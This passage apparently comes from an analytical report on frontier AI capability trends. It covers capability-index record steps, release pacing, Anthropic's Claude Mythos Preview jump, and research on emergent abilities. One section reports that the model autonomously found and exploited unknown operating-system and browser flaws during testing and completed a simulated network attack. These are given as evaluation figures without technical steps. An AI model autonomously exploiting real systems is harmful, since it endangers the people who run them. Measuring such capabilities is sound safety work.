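| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | 158.6 | 155.4–162.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 161.7 | 157.2–164.8 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 47 | 162.5 | 158.9–166.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The twelve steps add up to 25.8 points before rounding. The largest, o1's, is 23% of the total, and the three largest (o1, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) make up 46%. Three of twelve equal steps would make up 25%, so the gains are somewhat concentrated, though less than chance alone would produce. If someone cut a line at eleven random places, the three longest pieces would make up 57% of it on average.

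A few releases account for much of the rise if the count starts earlier. Between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, the record rose by 36.3 points in 17 steps, and o1-mini and o1 together account for 35% of that. Starting from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 adds GPT-4's own step, and three of the 18 releases, all from before 2025, then account for 52% of the rise. No release in the table since o1 has raised the record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the faster pace.

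Most of the individual steps are also too small to measure reliably. Only o1's interval (140.9 to 143.7) lies entirely above its predecessor's, and the other eleven pairs overlap. Models with overlapping intervals may still differ in ability, but the ranking of the smaller steps is unreliable. Luck also inflates record scores a little, because a model that happens to score too high is more likely to set a record, and the next model then has less room to improve on it.

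All twelve models and o1-mini fall inside Epoch AI's band, although GPT-5 Pro is only half a point above the bottom. This is a weak test, because Epoch AI fitted the line and the band to these same models. A jump among them would have pulled the line towards it and widened the band.

The size of each step was only weakly related to the wait before it. Across the twelve releases, the correlation is about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it turns slightly negative without o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the record by 2.0 points after 104 days, and o3 raised it by another 2.4 points 16 days later. Google and OpenAI had been working in parallel, so the 16-day gap is a poor measure of how long o3 took to develop.

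The size of some steps depends on which versions of a model are counted. OpenAI's Pro versions use more computing power on each question, and several set records on the same day a standard version came out. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7. Without GPT-5.5 Pro, the April 2026 step over GPT-5.4 Pro would have been 0.1 points instead of 3.2.

Claude Fable 5 beat the ECI record by only 0.8 points but made large gains on some individual benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, a software-engineering benchmark, it solved 65.5% of tasks, against 45.3% for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), this was the largest jump between consecutive frontier releases that the company had recorded on the benchmark. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The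 Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

Part of the contrast comes from which models are compared. Fable 5's 0.8-point step is measured against GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the ECI record, but Fable 5 scored 3.8 points above the standard GPT-5.5 and 4.8 above Claude Opus 4.8. Its safeguards may also have lowered its scores. When they flagged a prompt sent through Anthropic's API, the model refused, and testers could either count a failure or pass the prompt to Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback occurred on roughly 8% of the tasks in the testing company Artificial Analysis's own index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5's true step was therefore probably somewhat larger than 0.8 points.

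### One company at a time

The pooled record combines companies that release models at different times. A thief steals from one company, so each company's own record matters too. That record consists of the models that beat everything the company had released before.

| | All companies | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model counted | o1-mini, Sept 2024 | o1-mini, Sept 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Sept 2024 |
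| Last record by 1 Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Total rise | 25.8 | 25.1 | 24.4 |
| Number of steps | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Average step | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Largest step | 6.0 (o1) | 6.0 (o1) | 8.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Share of three largest | 46% | 61% | 74% |
| Same share if steps were equal | 25% | 33% | 43% |

The public record and the companies' own records rose by almost the same total, but the companies' own records rose in fewer, larger steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the public record by 2.0 points and Google's own by 8.4. Gemini 3 Pro raised them by 2.8 and 7.2. Before each release, OpenAI's models had already raised the public record most of the way from Google's previous best to the new model's score.

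OpenAI's record shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. GPT-5.2 Pro was 4.8 points better than GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's previous best, but Google had launched Gemini 3 Pro three weeks earlier, so the public frontier moved by only 2.0 points. o3 was 4.4 points above o1 but only 2.4 above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 90% intervals don't overlap for any of these four within-company steps, so the uncertainty that makes the pooled record hard to interpret doesn't account for them.

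Some of the greater concentration is automatic, because the top three steps make up a larger share of a record with fewer steps. If each company's rise were divided at random, the three largest steps would account for 67% of OpenAI's rise and 75% of Google's, close to the actual shares. The companies' records are no more uneven than we would expect from gains that arrive at irregular intervals in irregular amounts. The size of OpenAI's steps correlates with the wait before them at about 0.6, more strongly than in the pooled record, but nine steps are too few to read much into that.

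Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon is the most extreme case. Argon scored 166 on the ECI, against 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash about a month earlier (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). That gain of about 9 points equals more than seven months of progress at the faster pace, but it didn't raise the pooled record because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 169.

Flash models are Google's lighter line, so part of the 9-point gap comes from the difference between product classes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives a fairer comparison on a separate index, where Argon scores 53 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model above the Flash class, scores 30. The two models launched more than seven months apart, and launch scores alone don't show whether Google was improving steadily over that time.

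Anthropic's releases need a separate treatment, since the company had a stronger model in limited use before Fable 5 reached the public.

### More launches, smaller steps

According to The Decoder, the lead on the ECI has passed to a new model 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Nine of those changes moved the lead to a different company. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own leading model.

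The Decoder also observes that recent jumps are smaller and more frequent. Splitting the twelve steps at GPT-5's launch gives two periods of similar length and shows the pattern clearly.

| Period | Days | Steps | Average wait | Average step | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 329 | 5 | 66 days | 2.7 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 306 | 7 | 44 days | 1.8 | 14.9 |

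The average step shrank by a third while the pace of progress stayed the same. Anyone who judged progress by how impressive each launch looked would have wrongly concluded that it was slowing.

GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro but 23.8 points above GPT-4, and nine other record-setting models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If OpenAI and its rivals had released nothing in between, GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have looked like the largest jump in the record. Epoch AI compared benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using tests that mattered in each period, and found dramatic improvements in both.

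Companies have been releasing flagship models far more often. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of that drop came from more companies releasing models, but the gaps at individual companies shrank too. OpenAI's fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29 over the same period.

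These counts depend on what qualifies as a flagship. Segreto lists no frontier language model from Meta after April 2025, whereas Epoch AI's table includes Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026. The direction is still clear. If a company gains 14.2 points a year, each launch would add 4.0 points with a launch every 103 days, 2.0 points with one every 52 days, and 1.4 points with one every 35 days. Segreto attributes part of the change to companies no longer saving everything for an annual flagship, a switch they can make only once.

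Frequent launches should make a true jump easier to spot, because less ordinary progress builds up between them. A discovery that adds 8 points stands out against 2 points of ordinary progress but much less against 14. No jump that size has appeared in the public record since o1, which is decent evidence that no company has launched one all at once at the frontier, but weaker evidence that no company has made one internally. A developer would spread a sudden internal gain over several modest launches if it released a smaller model first, limited the computing used for each answer, or held back its best version.

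### The newest models

Releases after 1 September 2026 are a better test of Epoch AI's band because they were not used to fit it. 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra about a day later. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the first ECI scores were 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol.

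By 23 October, Astra's score was 169 and Fable 5.1's was 166. Astra's score had risen about 3 points without a new launch, which is more than most of the twelve steps in the table. Subtracting a September score from an October one would therefore give a meaningless step.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two versions of the index, so its scores can be used to convert roughly between them. It had 161.1 in the September table, and Astra is 4 points above it in Lee's scores, so Astra would be at about 165.1 on the September scale. Epoch AI's line, extended to Astra's release, was at 165.3. On this estimate, the record had risen by about 2.6 points since Claude Fable 5, with perhaps half a point from Fable 5.1 and the other two from Astra. Rounding could shift these figures by a point either way. Even without conversion, Astra's October score of 169 is within the early September band of 162.0 to 170.8.

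Astra's step also varied by field. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, 3 points behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave both models 53 overall, 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next round of launches came within about three months. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the leaders on the ECI. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon by late November, when *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called it an impressive improvement but overrated. Leading the index does not show how large a model's step was, which can be measured only by comparing scores for the new models and their predecessors on the same version of the index.

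## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump measured inside one company

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. It gave access only to a small group of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long test report published with the model, describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. The company also published a chart of its own progress over time. Mythos Preview is therefore the best-documented case of a large step in a model that the public could not use.

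The leap could mean that Anthropic was progressing faster than it had before, that the whole field had sped up, or that Anthropic had built a model unusually good at hacking. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

### How Anthropic tested its own trend

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), by fitting Epoch AI's public data and its own test results together. The fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only loosely linked. Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

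The company then took the best-scoring setting of each Claude model and dropped every model that had not beaten its predecessors. It fitted one line to the models before a breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean the pace had not changed. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

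*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter analysis of the jump, gives the slopes behind those two ratios. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview is the only model after the later break, so the steepest slope depends on a single new score, which is not enough to distinguish a level shift from a slope change. A level shift alone would produce ratios much like Anthropic's. Suppose the company's models had kept gaining 15.7 points a year, and Mythos Preview had scored 5.4 points above that line. The pace would be 48 points a year over the 61 days since Opus 4.6, about three times the old one, but 30 points a year over the 134 days since Opus 4.5, or 1.9 times the old one.

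Anthropic tested its result by removing groups of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also ran a walk-forward check, refitting the whole index at each past release date with only the data that existed then. This check matters because the break at Mythos Preview would mean little if every new Claude model had looked like a break on its own launch day. Anthropic published no figures from the walk-forward check.

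The error bars on Mythos Preview's score are wide. Anthropic computed them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to give a precise measurement of the model. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. The refits don't fully capture this uncertainty, because they draw only on tests that Anthropic had chosen. If Anthropic had tuned its models towards its internal tests, all 100 refits would share the bias.

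The April chart also contained a scaling mistake. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic assigned the score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it had released two models under that name. It corrected the scale nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores from the April chart therefore don't match later ones, but the slope ratios are unaffected because rescaling changes both slopes by the same factor.

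### How large the jump was, and from which date

Anthropic showed the AECI scores only in a chart. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from that chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain would take about six months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, about two months after releasing Opus 4.6 on 5 February.

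The "over eight months" in the title is the two-month wait multiplied by the slope ratio of 4.28. A slope of 67.4 points a year would add 11 points in 61 days, but the chart seems to show a gain of only eight. The author suspected an error in reading the chart. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it refitted the old trend line on the corrected scale, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year, and put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. The model was therefore five months ahead of the old trend line, compared with four months from the chart reading.

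These figures are all based on the date Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, and the public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The table applies the same eight-point gain to each date.

| Date given to the gain | Days since Opus 4.6's release | Points a year | Multiple of the old pace | Points above the old line |
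|---|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use, 24 February | 19 | 154 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Announcement, 7 April | 61 | 48 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Release of Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 124 | 24 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The tenfold speed-up in the first row is an artefact of measuring from a public release to an internal date. Opus 4.6 also existed inside Anthropic before its launch. If staff had used it for 42 days before its release, as they did Mythos Preview before its announcement, the time between the two internal dates would be 61 days and the multiple would fall back to three. If they had used it for three weeks, the multiple would be 4.7. The score is also for the final version of Mythos Preview, and the version staff got in February may have been weaker.

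The last row slightly understates the public's gain, because Fable 5 is probably a little stronger than Mythos Preview. Even so, the height above the old line varies less than threefold with the choice of date, while the multiple of the old pace varies more than sixfold, so the height is the better figure to quote, along with its date.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. A bend in the trend could be a sign of that, so the company had a particular reason to look for the cause. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI assistance had not caused such a speed-up.

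The most direct evidence came from interviews, in which the people behind the gains that Anthropic could identify confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic said this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave some outside reviewers more information, but everyone else has to take its word on what the advance was. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the jump the identified gains explain.

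Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the bend in the slope cannot show what Mythos Preview itself contributes to research. This is true, but it affects only which model would deserve the credit and is not evidence that AI played a small part.

The company's next argument used a staff survey, in which technical staff thought, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so Anthropic estimated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast. It thought that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If earlier models helped staff less than Mythos Preview did, the argument is even stronger for the period before it.

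The survey is weak evidence, however. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, fixed answer options and a sample answer of 1.25 that may have influenced respondents. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. That is also below two, but close enough that reaching two could hardly require a tenfold increase in uplift.

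Some staff claimed in the first weeks that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. This is useful evidence about Mythos Preview's later effect on research, but it has little bearing on how Anthropic built the model.

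The argument that AI did not cause the jump therefore depends mainly on interviews that the public cannot check. Anthropic was less confident that Mythos Preview fell below the threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

### The old line after Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the new trend would continue. Four models it released between April and July provided much of the answer.

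Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and scored about one point above the earlier trend line, within the usual scatter. Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, was also on trend. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic compared all three models on the same 11 evaluations. Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3.

The Opus results suggest that the jump was limited to a particular kind of model and not shared by everything Anthropic made that spring. *Claude Mythos #3* attributes the jump to size. It argues that Mythos Preview should score above a trend line fitted mostly to smaller models, because it is larger than any Opus model, and that the main advance was learning to train a model of that size usefully. Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence on whether Mythos Preview sped up research, because Opus 4.7 came out too soon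 to have benefited much.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic told those partners to expect something "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases, at less than half the price. Fable 5 is therefore a successor to Mythos Preview, and its public score is only a rough guide to the earlier model's score.

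Mythos 5 was also the first model whose score could show whether Mythos Preview's jump was a one-time gain or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. At 67.4 points a year, Anthropic would have gained nearly 12 points in the nine weeks after Mythos Preview, compared with fewer than three at the old pace. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic placed the model "modestly above" Mythos Preview and about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was not accelerating further.

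Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic gave it an AECI of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), compared with 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) for Mythos 5. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, and Anthropic saw no further change of slope. The scores since April are consistent with a one-off rise followed by progress at roughly the old pace. They rule out a lasting fourfold speed-up, but a small one is still possible because there are only four models and the error bars are wide.

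### Claude against its rivals

A company can make a large jump and still only catch up. Epoch AI's public scores, which don't depend on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, show this pattern. The table compares each model with the best rival available on its release date and with Epoch AI's trend line for the whole field.

| Model | Release date | Public ECI (90% interval) | Against best rival | Against field's trend |
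|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | −3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | −0.1 | −2.1 |

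Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. But its score was only half a point above the field's trend, well within Epoch AI's band. Most of the gain closed Anthropic's gap with the leaders.

The public scores also make a single break less clear. Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5 and scored 5.0 points higher, a slightly larger gain than Fable 5 made over Opus 4.8. On this index, Anthropic's faster progress had already begun in February, with a publicly available model. The AECI chart shows Opus 4.6 on the earlier trend line, so the two indices give different dates for when Anthropic's progress sped up.

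In April, Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to the public scale. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, Mythos Preview still broke the trend among Claude models on his converted scores, but not the trend for the field. It moved Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead.

Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion meant anything, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points to a possible error in it. Naam had used Claude to do the conversion, and the resulting score for Claude 3 Opus didn't match the public one, although most others did. *Claude Mythos #3* accepts the comparison with rivals but argues that Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models. Those models underperformed on the ECI because of particular weaknesses that Mythos Preview probably shares, so if it reached the frontier despite them, that is a real break from Anthropic's earlier trend.

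Later data allow a rough check that doesn't use Naam's conversion. On Anthropic's 11 evaluations, Mythos Preview was 4.2 points above Opus 4.7 and 2.8 above Opus 4.8. Adding those gaps to the two models' public scores puts Mythos Preview at 160.1 or 160.5. Points on the AECI and the public index are not exactly equivalent, so the estimate could be off by a point or two.

Epoch AI's trend line was at about 159.5 on 7 April, with a band from 156.6 to 164.1, so Mythos Preview would have been about a point above the line. If the model is dated to 24 February instead, it would have been two or three points above the line and still within the band. The best public model in early April, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, on 23 April. On this estimate, Mythos Preview led the public frontier by one or two points for about two weeks after its announcement.

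### METR's estimate

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

A 16-hour horizon would be on trend. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Extrapolating from there to 7 April gives 16.5 hours with METR's 131-day doubling time for the period since 2023, or 19 hours with the 89-day doubling time since 2024.

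But a jump would also fit the result. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicted time horizons of 40 hours for Mythos Preview and 19 hours for Opus 4.7, based on the close relationship between AECI scores and time horizons in earlier models. Both predictions are inside METR's interval. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, which is outside the interval, by counting the jump as 8.6 months of progress and assuming that time horizons double every three months. Counting the jump as six months would have given 48 hours.

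METR's longest task at the time took people 30 hours, and very few of its tasks took more than 16. The test could show that Mythos Preview was at least roughly on trend, but it had too few hard tasks to distinguish a time horizon of 16 hours from one of 40.

### The jump in cyber skills

Anthropic's strongest language was about hacking. During testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic gave this as the main reason for restricting it. The Opus 4.8 system card has results for Mythos Preview and two later models, all tested without safeguards. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a short description. In the Firefox test, it starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and tries to turn one into a working attack. ExploitBench measures how many of 16 capabilities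 a model gains while attacking V8, another JavaScript engine.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox, full working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| ExploitBench, capabilities out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |

Mythos Preview completed a Firefox exploit eight times as often as a model that Anthropic released seven weeks later, but it led that model by only four percentage points on CyberGym.

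The writer Scott Alexander, in a passage reproduced in *Claude Mythos #3*, explained such contrasts by arguing that any steady improvement can look sudden if the test counts only successes above some level of difficulty. On Cybench, an older hacking benchmark, models had climbed from 17% to 100% over 18 months.

The formula behind the ECI helps to separate the two effects. Converting each percentage p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), undoes the S-shaped curve. On this scale, Opus 4.8 is 2.1 units above Opus 4.7 on full Firefox exploits, and Mythos Preview is 3.2 units above Opus 4.8. For partial control the gaps are 1.4 and 1.1, and on CyberGym both are about 0.3. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 was therefore 0.8 to 1.6 times the gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which took six weeks. Adding the seven weeks between the announcements of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 puts Mythos Preview roughly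 three to four months ahead of the Opus series. One pair of Opus models is weak evidence of the series' pace, but the estimate is no larger than the four to five months that the AECI gives for general capability.

*Claude Mythos #3* argues in reply to Alexander that a threshold can still be what matters in practice. An attacker gains little from an exploit that almost works. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar change when it tested Mythos Preview. Earlier models already solved over 90% of its beginner and advanced hacking puzzles, which left little room for improvement. But Mythos Preview was the first model to finish every step of a long simulated attack called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, though it failed to complete another exercise, Cooling Tower. The institute concluded that the model could attack weakly defended systems on its own.

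The evidence therefore supports a step change for Anthropic, a one-off gain of four to five months over the company's own trend, but not for the whole field, because rivals' public models were already close to the same level. In cybersecurity, the underlying skill may have risen no faster than general capability, but the rise was enough for Mythos Preview to finish attacks rather than only start them. For two months, no model of its class was on general sale.

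## What training experiments say about why steps occur

Scores published at release cannot show whether a model's ability jumped or rose steadily before then. Training experiments give better evidence, because researchers can change one factor at a time and test a model long before its training ends.

### Predicting GPT-4 from much smaller models

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how bad its predictions are. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.105 if the model gave that token a 90% chance, and 0.010 if it gave it a 99% chance.

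Average loss falls smoothly as developers put more computing power into training. A scaling law is a formula for that fall, and OpenAI used this one for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c come from fitting the formula to smaller models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computing removes. If b were −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing would shrink the first term by 11%.

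According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting the formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and it was very close to the actual loss.

Loss alone is a poor guide to what a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, assuming that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

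The method works only for problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate of zero, so it leaves out the problems on which a new ability would be most noticeable. Extrapolation can also get the direction of change wrong. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell as earlier models grew, then rose with GPT-4.

GPT-4 was one of the largest steps in the public record, yet OpenAI could predict part of it from small experiments. A company can deliberately produce a large step by paying for a much bigger training run, without a surprise discovery.

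### How steady improvement produces sudden scores

Many tests give a model credit only if everything in its answer is right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and the model gets each step right with probability p. If mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing the task is p^50.

| Success per step | Success on 50 steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
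|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 14 |
| 0.98 | 36.4% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 69 |
| 0.995 | 77.8% | 138 |

As success per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, success on the whole task rises from about 0.5% to about 60%. Someone who tested only the whole task would see little improvement until the per-step rate passed 0.95, and then a large jump. The last column is inversely proportional to the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle tasks about ten times as long.

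*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this argument for long tasks and finds that the growth becomes steep above about 80% accuracy per step. It also finds that real models' accuracy is not constant over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes. The table is therefore only a rough guide, because declining accuracy would make the real results worse and corrections would make them better.

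Taking logarithms removes the apparent leap. The value of −ln(success) for the whole task is 50 times its value for one step, so as the success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, both values fall by the same factor, about ten. This helps explain why OpenAI could predict the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argues that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, each larger model might have skills that its developer did not expect.

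The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps came from how answers were scored. They had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer earned credit, scores rose sharply at the larger model sizes. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead, the same outputs showed steady improvement. They also ran many more test questions and found that even the small models were right more often than chance. A small test can miss this, because a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

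Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks behind many of the claims. Two scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities there. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model rates the correct option most likely, and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under a score based on the probabilities the model gave each option. Strict scoring could even make image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

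Some scores are hard to forecast even when a model's underlying ability improves gradually. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traced this difficulty on multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give the wrong options. A model that raises the right option's probability from 30% to 40% still gets no credit if it gives a wrong option 45%.

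By 2025 the evidence was less one-sided. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which jumps persisted under continuous measures. It also argues that a model may perform no better than chance on a hard task until its pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Part of the disagreement was over the word "emergence", which, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), researchers used both for sudden jumps and for abilities that developers had not explicitly trained.

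*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for real jumps. The study used Pythia, a family of small open models with checkpoints from throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs of each size from different random starting points. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

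The jump came at a different point in each run. All 20 models at the two largest sizes made the jump, but some of the smaller models never did, and larger models jumped earlier on average. To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens a model draws on. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance.

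A sudden change can have an earlier warning sign. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found an equally sharp rise in Pythia models' ability to copy sequences, but a simpler attention pattern that copying relies on had formed earlier. In one model from OLMo, another open family, the simpler pattern was present at 8 billion tokens of training and copying at 12 billion. In a later OLMo model, the pattern came at 1 billion tokens and copying at 21 billion.

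These are basic skills in small models, and they appear early. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) could identify about two-thirds of a similar mechanism after 0.3% to 2% of training in three models with about a billion weights each. An index such as the ECI also combines many skills, so if they appear at different times, their separate jumps add up to a smooth rise.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that as models scaled up, accuracy improved on some tasks, levelled off on others and sometimes got worse. Even so, a neural network given a model's results so far could predict its later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points. A sudden jump in general capability would need a cause that improved many skills at once, and these experiments show no example of one.

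### Larger runs, new methods and longer thinking

A much larger pretraining run can improve many skills together. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff as saying that they had treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increment. They could predict a new model's loss, but called the added intelligence that came with it "mysterious".

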